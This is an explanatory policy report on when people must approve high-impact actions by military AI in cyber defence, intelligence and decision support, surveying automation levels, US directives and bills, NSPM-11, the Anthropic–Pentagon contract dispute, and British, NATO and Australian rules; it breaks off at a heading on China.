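# Human approval of high-impact actions by military AI in cyber defence, intelligence and decision support

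## What it means for a person to approve an AI system's action

Armed forces use AI systems to defend their computer networks, analyse intelligence and recommend decisions to commanders. Many policies on these systems require a person to approve high-impact actions, which are those where an error would cause serious harm or where nobody could undo the action in time to prevent that harm. Approval, or "sign-off", means that an authorised person decides, before the system's action takes effect, that it may go ahead.

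### Disabling an officer's account

Take an invented but ordinary case. At 02:10 a logistics officer's account signs in to a military network from a foreign city and starts copying files from a server the officer has never used. A cyber defence agent is monitoring the network. (The term covers any AI system that can itself change a network, for example by isolating a computer or disabling an account.)

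The agent does the detection by matching the odd sign-in with the odd copying and scoring the pair as a probable stolen password. It also recommends disabling the account, rather than ending the session or forcing a new password.

The agent then holds the action back and sends a request for approval to the analyst on the night shift. How much the analyst can help depends largely on what the request contains. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, a proposed rulebook for such agents, want the screen to show the assets affected, the agent's uncertainty, the consequences of the action and whether anyone can reverse it. Garrett (2026) writes in *Speed as a Weapon*, an article from US Army Cyber Command, that a commander needs to see the threat, its effect on operations and the options for striking back.

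The analyst decides whether to approve the action, refuse it or ask for a milder one. For example, the analyst would refuse if the travel register showed that the officer flew to that city on Tuesday to arrange a resupply, but would approve if it showed the officer was in barracks.

After approval, the agent disables the account and closes its open sessions. Software also creates the record, which Kang and colleagues want to include the alerts, the model version, the confidence scores, the commands and any human override, stored where the agent cannot rewrite them.

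A person acts at only one of the six steps, when the analyst answers yes or no at 02:10. Other people shaped the remaining steps months earlier, when they chose the agent's data and alarm thresholds.

Commercial security software already uses human approval for some actions. In Microsoft Defender, people with the right permissions can review, approve or reject pending actions. Defender takes some other actions without approval, and a person can re-enable a disabled account afterwards, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. Governments have disclosed less. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) surveys the defensive AI that governments have publicly acknowledged using, and finds only systems that detect and alert, with an analyst keeping authority over each action. Governments may not keep to such systems. DefenseScoop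 reported in August 2026 that US Army Cyber Command had set up a task force to try out AI for uses ranging from staff paperwork to agents that hunt for intruders on the Defense Department's network.

### When the machine itself does nothing

A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends, and leaves the action to people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that militaries have had such systems since the 1970s. The early ones ran on hand-built decision trees, while current ones learn from data, pick out vehicles in sensor feeds, rank courses of action and nominate targets. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one product marketed for its speed.

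Suppose the system ranks forty intelligence reports by how likely they are to concern a planned attack. It detects and recommends as before, but it doesn't request approval, because it only displays a list and has no action to hold back. The high-impact step comes when a person adopts the output, such as when an analyst copies the top report into the commander's morning brief or a targeting officer moves a building from the ranked list into a strike plan.

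The rule "The system shall take no high-impact action without human approval" constrains the cyber defence agent, but a decision-support system always complies with it, because the system only produces lists and people take the actions. The software may not register that somebody adopted its output, so there is no record of that moment unless the organisation creates one. A report ranked thirty-first may also go unopened without anyone deciding to ignore it, and a sign-off at the end of the process will not bring it to anyone's attention. Bode (2025) makes a related criticism in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, arguing that a focus on the human at the end of the process draws attention away from earlier stages such as data preparation.

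### In, on and out of the loop

Most policy writing describes these arrangements in terms of a loop. A person is *in the loop* if they approve each action before it happens, as the night analyst does. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts within set limits while they supervise and can stop it. In the analyst's case, the agent would disable the account at 02:11 and the analyst could call it off. *Out of the loop* means that the system acts without a supervisor who could step in. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* gives the example of a missile defence system that can respond to an incoming threat without human input once every subsystem shows green. Officers tend to say they would not use this last arrangement for cyber tools. Novotny, a Cyber Command official, told Axios, "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" (*How Cyber Command is building its AI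 cyber war playbook*, 2026).

The image of a human in the loop comes from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces it to diagrams of a sensor, a controller and an actuator in a circuit, into which an engineer could insert a human operator. The paper argues that decision systems contain no such circuit. This objection seems right for the ranked intelligence reports, where information comes from many sources and the outcome does not routinely feed back to them. It is weaker for the cyber defence agent, which senses a network, changes it and senses it again.

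Engineers have graded automation on a ten-level scale since the 1970s, and this scale is older and finer than the loop terms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built the levels into a method for deciding which functions to automate and how far. SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, has a plain-language version of the scale, which applies to the officer's account roughly as follows.

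| Level | What the computer does | At 02:10 | Usual loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The analyst spots the sign-in and disables the account by hand | None needed |
| 2–4 | Lists options, ranks them, or recommends one | The analyst reads the advice and does the disabling | In the loop |
| 5 | Executes its recommendation if a person approves | The agent waits for a yes | In the loop |
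| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then executes | The agent counts down sixty seconds | On the loop |
| 7 | Executes, then always informs a person | The analyst gets a notice that the account is off | On the loop, if the analyst can still step in |
| 8–9 | Executes, and informs a person only on request or when its own rules call for it | The analyst may find out in the morning | Out of the loop |
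| 10 | Acts without reference to people | The officer finds out first | Out of the loop |

The distinction that matters for approval is between levels 5 and 6. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the scale treats this as one more increment, although the person's role changes in kind. At level 5 the system cannot act until a person approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless a person intervenes during the veto window. The difference shows when the analyst is away. At level 5 the account stays open and the copying continues, while at level 6 the system disables the account. The phrase "subject to human review" could describe either level, so it doesn't show whether a system needs approval to act.

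The 2000 paper also split automation into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. This is more useful here than a single scale. The cyber defence agent gathers and analyses information with almost no human help, recommends one option, then waits for approval. The system that ranks intelligence reports may be just as automated in its analysis, but it does not carry out actions. A claim that a product "operates at level 5" therefore leaves most of the product undescribed. Newer schemes have mostly become coarser. *Self-Healing by design* (2026), on networks that repair themselves, has three levels. At the middle level, the system makes limited configuration changes alone, but "several actions" need a person's approval, and whoever configures the system has to decide which ones.

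Writers also use the term "human on the loop" differently. Baum and Laux count a person who sets the system's limits in advance as a kind of human on the loop. Boardman and McNeish, two researchers at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, say in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that the term normally means an operator who monitors the system and can intervene in real time. The real-time meaning is safer in a written requirement, because otherwise a form signed months earlier could count as supervision.

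### Approving, supervising, stopping and answering for it

"Human oversight" commonly refers to four separate things: approving an action, supervising a system, being able to stop it, and being answerable for what it does. Official guidance has begun to distinguish them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists live monitoring, interruption, mandatory approval and later auditing as control points at different moments of a task. In another chapter, it tells organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies. The officer's account shows how far the four can diverge.

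Suppose the night analyst has only the power to approve requests. After clicking yes at 02:12, the analyst cannot see what the agent does, is not permitted to halt it and, since the unit's rules place responsibility higher up, does not have to answer for the result. Baum and Laux hold that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgment, has not become an overseer.

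Kang and colleagues count a dashboard as oversight only if a qualified person can both understand the AI system's action and override it in time. Suppose a contractor watches an agent's dashboard all night. The contractor sees and understands the sign-in, the request and the disabled account, but can only telephone someone if something looks wrong. Kang and colleagues would not accept this as oversight, because the contractor cannot override the agent.

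Down the corridor a network engineer can cut off the agent's credentials in seconds. The engineer never sees individual requests and learns of trouble only when people ring up to complain. That is the power to stop, without approval or supervision, and it has a limit that is easy to miss. Halting the agent at 02:13 does not bring back an account that the agent disabled at 02:12. Somebody has to restore it, which is a separate permission and often a separate person. Kang and colleagues treat the ability to intervene as something to measure. They define it as the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within an allowed time, given the agent's current degree of autonomy and the moment:

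P_int(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ | s, t]

Here s is the degree of autonomy, t is the moment and τ is the time allowed. An organisation would estimate the number from its acknowledgement logs, whether the override channels were working, and who was actually on call. The number is probably much lower at 02:10 on a Sunday than at noon on a Monday.

The colonel who put the agent into service is asleep when the account is disabled. As accountable owner, the named person who set the agent's limits and accepted the remaining risk, the colonel answers for the disabled account without having approved it, watched it or had any chance to stop it. This is not wrong in itself, since commanders answer for a great deal that happens while they sleep. The problem arises when an organisation blames somebody who had no real choice. Boardman and McNeish use the term nominal human control for cases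 where designers include a person mainly to satisfy policy, and that person has too little time, understanding or power to affect the outcome, then serves as a "moral crumple zone" when the system fails. A night analyst with ten seconds per request and a warning about slow response times is in roughly that position.

### Why require approval, and what it costs

Three reasons for requiring approval recur, and they do not all ask for the same thing.

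The most obvious reason to require approval is that a person may catch an error. The analyst had the travel register and the agent did not. Kang and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in which an agent mistakes mass file-renaming on a critical server for ransomware and isolates the machine. The renaming was part of an approved data migration, and isolating the server takes down a service that customers were using. Someone who knew about the migration could have prevented the outage. Approval can catch such errors only if the approver knows something the software does not, or at least looks at the evidence afresh. People often fail to look afresh because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence.

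Human approval also matters because legal duties fall on people and states, and investigators need to find a human decision to attach those duties to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when several AI agents divide a task among themselves, it becomes hard to tell which component caused a bad outcome, let alone who should answer for it. A sign-off records who approved an action and when, but holding that person responsible is fair only if they had a real choice.

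Of the three reasons for requiring approval, command authority is the most specific to the military. Disabling a logistics officer's account during an operation takes support away from another commander's mission, and whether to take that risk is a question of rank and orders as much as of network security. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, told DefenseScoop, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." When command authority is the reason for requiring approval, the right approver may be someone different. The night analyst is well placed to catch an error about the sign-in but has no authority over the resupply.

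But waiting for approval takes time, and meanwhile whoever holds the stolen password keeps copying. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), writing mostly about medicine and finance in *AI and Human Oversight*, accept that human review supports accuracy and accountability but can slow urgent decisions. In network defence, delay gives an opponent more time, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) includes this among the conditions that justify giving a system more autonomy. Breaking Defense reported Eubank asking how AI could get defenders to a place "where we're not limited by human speed anymore". One answer is to let the agent act at once inside pre-authorised limits, meaning a class of actions that a named person has allowed in advance.

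A rough calculation can compare the harm that approval prevents with the harm caused by waiting for it. Let p be the chance that the alarm is genuine, w the harm of disabling an innocent officer's account, c the share of false alarms that the analyst catches, d the damage an intruder does per minute, and t the minutes the request waits. Approval then prevents harm of about (1 − p) × c × w, while the delay allows harm of about p × d × t. If four alarms in five are genuine, the analyst catches half of the false ones, and a wrongful lockout does as much harm as a hundred minutes of intrusion, approval is worth having for waits of up to about twelve minutes. This leaves out the chance that the analyst wrongly refuses to act on a real intrusion, which would shorten that time. Reducing t may also reduce c, because an analyst under pressure to answer in thirty seconds will probably catch fewer false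 alarms.

That calculation does not include legal responsibility or command authority. A force may decide that only a commander can disconnect a fellow officer from the network during an operation, and accept losing some files while someone wakes the commander.

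## Checking which United States rules apply

A US programme office can check four sources to find out whether a person must approve its system's actions: the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, the president's memorandum on AI in national security, Congress's annual defence acts, and the contract with the supplier. The public texts do not require a person to approve each high-impact action by cyber defence agents or decision-support systems. For weapons, whether approval is required depends on how the office classifies the weapon. Rules of engagement, classified orders and a command's own instructions may add requirements, so an office that finds none in the public rules still has to ask its lawyers and chain of command.

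### Directive 3000.09

People who discuss American rules on human control are usually referring to a phrase in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...", and sets out how to get permission to build and field one. That procedure would make little sense if a person had to approve every shot.

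The human judgment can come before the weapon selects a target. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence acts, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the phrase as "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon. On that reading, a commander could study a stretch of road, conclude that only enemy vehicles use it, and switch on a weapon that picks its own targets there. This would count as exercising judgment even if nobody approved the individual engagements. How much judgment is "appropriate" remains open because the phrase has never had a clear definition, as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

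Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon itself before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, these officials check that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must either end the engagement or get more input from its operator, so a weapon that always ended the engagement in such cases would meet this requirement without ever seeking operator input.

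Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if they target only equipment and an operator supervises them and can stop them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review. Their definition contains the directive's closest equivalent to approval of individual actions, because they may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An office that avoids the senior review by calling its weapon semi-autonomous therefore commits to having a person choose the targets. That commitment is limited, since one choice can cover a whole formation and the weapon may still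 control when it fires.

For cyber defence and intelligence work, the directive's exclusions matter more than any of this. The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" or to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover the agent that disables the logistics officer's account. Nor would it cover an offensive cyber tool, because the cyberspace exclusion does not distinguish between attack and defence. Software that ranks intelligence reports is also excluded.

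Software that recommends targets is harder to classify. Under the directive's definition, the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon system may automate include cueing potential targets to operators and prioritising selected ones. If the software is part of the weapon system, the directive applies and an operator must keep the decision on targets. The directive probably does not apply if the same software is used in a planning cell to produce a list that officers copy into a strike plan. Lawyers could argue either way, however, because the directive uses the department's dictionary definition of "weapon system", which includes related equipment and services as well as the weapon. An office should settle the question early because the answer determines whether the directive's rules on testing, training and interfaces apply.

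The department's February 2020 ethical principles for AI, which the directive reprints, are broader and cover the department's AI capabilities in general. They ask personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. A cyber defence agent that nobody could switch off would breach these principles, but an agent would not breach them merely by disabling accounts without asking for approval.

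### NSPM-11 and the guidance it replaced

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It covers the Defense Department (which the administration calls the "Department of War"), the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. It therefore applies to the cyber tools and decision-support systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

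The memorandum has four pillars. "Adoption" requires agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and remove unnecessary barriers. "Adaptation" means building on commercial and open-source products from a range of suppliers. "Assurance" requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies to ensure that no company can cut off a system that troops depend on. "Accountability" prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answer for compliance. This duty to answer for compliance concerns only civil liberties and privacy, so it would not obviously cover a colonel whose AI agent locked an innocent officer out of the network.

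Any approval requirement in the memorandum would come under assurance, from the word "controllable", which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed. This definition does not require prior approval, because corrective action can come after the event. An agent that disabled the officer's account at 02:11 without asking, and let an engineer restore it at 02:20, would be controllable in this sense. On the ten-level scale of automation, a system at level 7, which acts and then informs a person, could meet this definition. The memorandum uses the phrase "human oversight" once, in a complaint that competitors pay it little regard.

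NSPM-11 also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* of October 2024, and its associated guidance. The main guidance was a governance framework for national security uses of AI. It required agencies to identify their high-impact uses and to provide appropriate human consideration or oversight of the resulting decisions and actions, with clear human accountability and a way to escalate to senior leaders. High-impact uses included finished intelligence analysis produced by AI alone, and malicious software that AI could rewrite or spread without human oversight.

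EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The group has a point about guardrails on human oversight, because the new memorandum doesn't replace an earlier written duty covering cyber and intelligence uses with anything equally specific. But the old duty was weaker than an approval requirement, since "consideration or oversight" could mean reviewing an action after it took effect. An agency could therefore have complied with the 2024 framework while letting an AI agent disable accounts on its own.

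### The replacements due in September 2026

In NSPM-11 the president set a 90-day deadline for three further documents: an updated Directive 3000.09, a policy governing AI in national security systems generally, and a classified annex. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026.

None of the three appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 directive is still the version to use. The lack of news about the annex is little evidence either way, since the government would not publish a classified document and need not announce it. The directive could also have changed without publicity, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that the fiscal 2024 defence act requires the department to brief the congressional defence committees on any change within 30 days and explain its reasons.

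The Pentagon has been reorganising its work on autonomy. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for a command that Pete Hegseth, the department's head, had proposed two months earlier. An office that needs a ruling on the directive in 2027 may have to ask different people.

Nobody outside government can say whether the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" will survive the update. NSPM-11 calls for a directive under which AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and does not mention human judgment. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. Tan (2026), in *The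 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the department should update its existing definitions but keep their basic structure.

The governance policy may matter more for cyber and intelligence systems, because it would cover them directly. The president told its drafters to keep it consistent, "to the extent appropriate", with M-25-21, a 2025 Office of Management and Budget memorandum that governs AI in civilian agencies. M-25-21 requires human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to each high-impact use. The drafters are free to leave that requirement out, but including it would restore something like the 2024 duty.

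An office that can't wait for these documents could base its approval requirement on the 2023 directive and set a date to recheck it. It will probably need to recheck more than once, because NSPM-11 requires each agency to align its policies with the new guidance once it is out and then review them every year.

### What Congress requires now

The fiscal 2026 defence act is already law. It requires the department to report to Congress and assess its AI systems, but it does not set rules for approving individual actions.

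Section 1061 requires the department to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09's requirements for a weapon. The notice must give the reasons for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues see a gap because the department need not report again if it extends a waiver beyond the expected period.

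Section 1533 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses. The framework is due in June 2027, and assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department, so an agent that a dozen analysts supervise in one operations centre might not count as major, even if it could disconnect thousands of people.

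Section 1535 sets up a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI. The committee must give Congress a report by 31 January 2027 that includes guardrails to "maintain appropriate human decision-making". As of the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the committee had met. The report, if delivered, could be the first departmental statement on human decisions that isn't confined to weapons.

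### What the fiscal 2027 bills would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in the bill it approved in June 2026. According to Liang, the bill would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law and spell out some of what it involves. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its operation. The system would need fail-safes that allow manual control, adequate monitoring data for its controllers, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The department would also run an incident repository covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

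Supervision plus a means to intervene describes a person on the loop, so the bill would make that arrangement the legal minimum for the systems it covers and leave approval of each action optional. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the measure as essentially a ban on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The quoted phrase comes from the directive and leaves the same latitude. The records and the repository may be more useful in practice. Outsiders now have almost no way to learn how often operators stopped a bad engagement, or failed to, and a log of near misses would begin to provide that information.

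The human-responsibility provisions probably would not reach cyber defence. They concern the "use of force", and the committee took substantial parts of their text from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). That bill defines the use of force as kinetic military force against a target, lethal or not, and disabling an account is not kinetic. The committee covered AI agents in two other sections of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), one on an "ecosystem" for using agents "at scale and speed" and the other on security standards for them.

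The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year from enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons, and it lists topics for the update to address. Basumallik and colleagues quote one of these, a requirement for procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating such use of force". The department would have to specify who authorises the use of force, separately from who supervises it and who can stop it, but would not have to require that anyone authorise each engagement. The Senate version does not mention the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether a deputy secretary could still waive the review once the standards were in statute.

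Members of Congress also introduced separate bills. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports on a House bill under which any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon would be subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", a department could comply by choosing oversight and never requiring approval. A more demanding clause would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets using a source that is not AI. This would give the approver some independent evidence, which an approval requirement alone would not provide.

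Two Senate bills come closer to covering the systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would set design and safety requirements for weapon systems whose AI can "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". Kirsten Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) lists cyber operations and time-sensitive decision support among the uses that the defence secretary could designate as high-consequence.

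Negotiators on the defence bill worked from the Senate committee's version and the one that the House passed on 22 July. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise text on 8 December 2026. A day later it was still a bill, which would authorise about $1.14 trillion according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). Compromise texts often drop or soften what one chamber proposed, so an office should look for the provisions on autonomous weapons and human oversight in the December text rather than design to the June versions.

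### Whether a supplier may insist on approval

The company that makes a model can also require human approval through its terms of use. The Pentagon has tried to prevent this. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

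The dispute concerned Anthropic's condition on weapons that select and engage targets with no person involved, not human approval in general. Had the Pentagon accepted the condition, a Claude-based agent could still have disabled accounts or isolated servers without human approval. But the same principle would apply to a supplier that wanted a person to approve every disconnection of a military network.

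The government's case rests mainly on who has the authority to decide. Commanders answer to civilian leaders, who answer to voters, and a software company is not part of that chain. NSPM-11 makes this argument when it ties public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". A practical worry is that a supplier that can enforce its conditions can presumably switch the product off, perhaps during an operation, and troops who rely on it would bear the consequences. Different suppliers might also impose different conditions, leaving a commander with one approval rule for the intelligence tool and another for the network agent. Pentagon officials also said during the dispute that they did not intend to use AI in the ways Anthropic feared, and that following the law was the military's responsibility.

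Speed is also a concern. Basumallik and colleagues quote the AI strategy that Hegseth issued on the same day in January, which states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Someone who believes that would see a supplier's approval condition as a delay that the enemy doesn't face.

Anthropic's first argument is about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. A manufacturer knows things about how its product fails that a buyer may not, and manufacturers of other dangerous goods routinely refuse to support uses they consider unsafe. The term "any lawful use" also adds little protection where no law applies. Under the rules described above, a cyber defence agent that never asks permission breaks no public approval rule, so its use is likely to be lawful.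 Policy can also change quickly. The president gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09, whereas a contract term lasts until both parties agree to change it.

The government has the better argument about who should hold the final decision. A supplier cannot see most classified operations, does not know who is on shift, and could enforce an approval rule only by refusing service, a crude response to one bad disconnection. The argument about reliability is still valid. If a model's maker believes it makes too many mistakes to act alone, the accountable owner should consider that evidence before deciding which actions need sign-off, whatever the contract allows.

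NSPM-11 has since strengthened the government's position with suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. A supplier that keeps insisting on approval conditions could lose its business with every national security agency.

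None of this stops the government from requiring approval itself. An office can specify that the agent must hold certain actions until an authorised person approves them, buy that feature from the supplier, and control the settings itself, so that the supplier cannot block anything. The position is less clear when a model's maker has trained it to refuse some actions unless a person has approved them, because officials could treat the refusal as a company preventing use. An office that wants such behaviour should write it into the specification, so that the model refuses on the government's instruction.

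### The rules by type of system

The table summarizes the rules as of early December 2026, based on the public texts. The entries for the two fiscal 2027 bills describe the committee versions of June 2026, which are not law.

| Instrument | Weapon | Cyber capability | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Applies. No approval of each engagement, but an operator must select the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon | Excluded | Excluded, unless the software is part of a weapon system |
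| NSPM-11 | Applies. Requires monitoring and corrective action, not approval | Same as for weapons | Same as for weapons |
| Fiscal 2026 defence act | Notice to Congress of waivers; no approval rule | Assessment of major AI systems; no approval rule | Assessment of major AI systems; no approval rule |
| Senate committee bill, fiscal 2027 | Supervision, means to intervene or terminate, and records of target selection; no approval of each engagement | Security standards for AI agents; human-responsibility rule probably does not reach them | Unclear; most likely to apply where the output feeds a use of force |
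| House committee bill, fiscal 2027 | Procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and terminates force | Probably none, unless the action counts as a use of force | Unclear; most likely to apply where the output feeds a use of force |
| "Any lawful use" contract policy | Supplier may not impose its own approval condition; the government may | Same as for weapons | Same as for weapons |

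## Checking what allies and international bodies require

An office that works with allies also has to check their rules. Britain, NATO, Australia and China all promise that people will stay in control of military AI, or at least responsible for it, but none of their main public texts requires a person to approve each high-impact action. Most of these texts cover cyber defence agents and decision-support systems, which Directive 3000.09 largely leaves out. The British and Australian policies also require assurance and record-keeping, which could delay a system or keep it out of service.

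### The United Kingdom

The main British text is Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It is a departmental directive, not a law, and it binds the ministry's own staff. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice, so anyone citing a provision needs to check which word it uses.

Under the directive, people "must" be involved throughout a system's life in a way that suits the context and achieves "meaningful human control over the operation and effects of the autonomous system". This does not require a person to approve each action. The policy paper behind the directive, the UK Ministry of Defence's *AMBITIOUS, SAFE, RESPONSIBLE* (2022), accepts that control can consist of setting a weapon's operating limits in advance. A person on the loop could satisfy the wording, and so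 could a commander who set pre-authorised limits and then did not supervise the system.

Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness", Computer Weekly reported. The criticism is fair to the phrase but too harsh on the directive, which also requires each project to set out where human involvement happens in every agreed context of use and who is ultimately accountable. If the context changes, the project has to re-examine both. An auditor can check whether the project has documented this, even if the only human involvement described is a commander setting limits in advance.

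The directive covers software in digital information systems across defence. Its examples include tools that develop courses of action, plan logistics or recognise objects in surveillance imagery, and it excludes search engines and low-risk office tools. Cyber defence is not among the examples, but the scope is broad enough that the directive would very probably apply to an agent bought to protect a military network. The UK government's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record a request from the ministry's ethics advisers that a refreshed policy document cover agentic AI and cyber security risks.

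Two provisions apply directly to decision support. Staff must label documents and images that AI helped to produce, and where a system gives an operator "advice", the project should identify other sources of information. The second provision is optional, although it matters more for approval because it gives the approver independent evidence.

The directive does contain a scheme of approvals, but these are approvals of projects and uses, not of individual actions. Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating that combines impact and likelihood, and the rating decides who must approve it:

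| Risk rating | Who approves the use |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry that owns the system, which may delegate |

The rating measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A project that relies on human approval can therefore be rated too low if the approval doesn't catch errors. Suppose a cyber defence agent that can disable accounts would be rated severe without human approval, and the project team argues that an analyst's sign-off lowers the rating to moderate. The decision then moves from the second permanent secretary down to the owning organisation. If the analyst in fact approves every request within four seconds,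 the risk is still severe and nobody senior has looked at it. A project team that counts human approval as a safeguard should include evidence that it catches errors.

Each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) records that they have done so. This officer must ensure that proper assurance is in place, and must understand and accept the risk when a system arrives from another organisation. The role is close to that of accountable owner, although one officer may cover hundreds of systems and know little about any particular agent's limits. The executive board of each part sends the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance.

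There is little public evidence of the scheme's results. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, it is hard to tell whether human involvement in targeting prevents that harm.

### NATO and Australia

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principle on responsibility calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and says that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Another requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Both closely follow the Pentagon's 2020 principles. The NATO principles cover AI in defence generally, including cyber defence and decision support, but they are political commitments that each ally carries out through its own rules. According to the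 UK Ministry of Defence, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is developing a certification standard, which may eventually make compliance easier to check.

Australia's policy is newer and concentrates on accountability. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires every AI capability to have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for its actions and outcomes. The officer may delegate authority but stays accountable. As Accountable Officer, the colonel who was asleep when the agent disabled an account at 02:12 would still answer for that action. When a system moves to a new stage of its life cycle, for example from acquisition into service, the department must document the handover to a new officer.

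The Accountable Officer also chooses the "control model", the policy's term for how people and the system interact. The options include a person in the loop, a person on the loop and "Machine-Machine-Teaming", so the policy does not rule out an arrangement in which no person approves anything. The policy requires the control model to suit the system's purpose and limits, and the officer must document and accept the risks.

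The policy covers both warfighting and support functions, and its listed uses include protecting systems from cyber threats. A major exception is the Australian Signals Directorate, which follows its own ethical framework. The directorate is the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency and the lead publisher of the Five Eyes guidance on AI agents. An office that plans to share a cyber defence agent with Australia therefore needs to know which organisation will run it.

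An article on The Cove, an Australian Army professional development site, points out that the policy states principles without defining the standard for a commander with ninety seconds to decide on an AI-generated target. It offers draft unit procedures as a stopgap. The criticism seems right, because the policy identifies who is accountable for a bad strike but not what a commander should check before authorising a strike.

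### China

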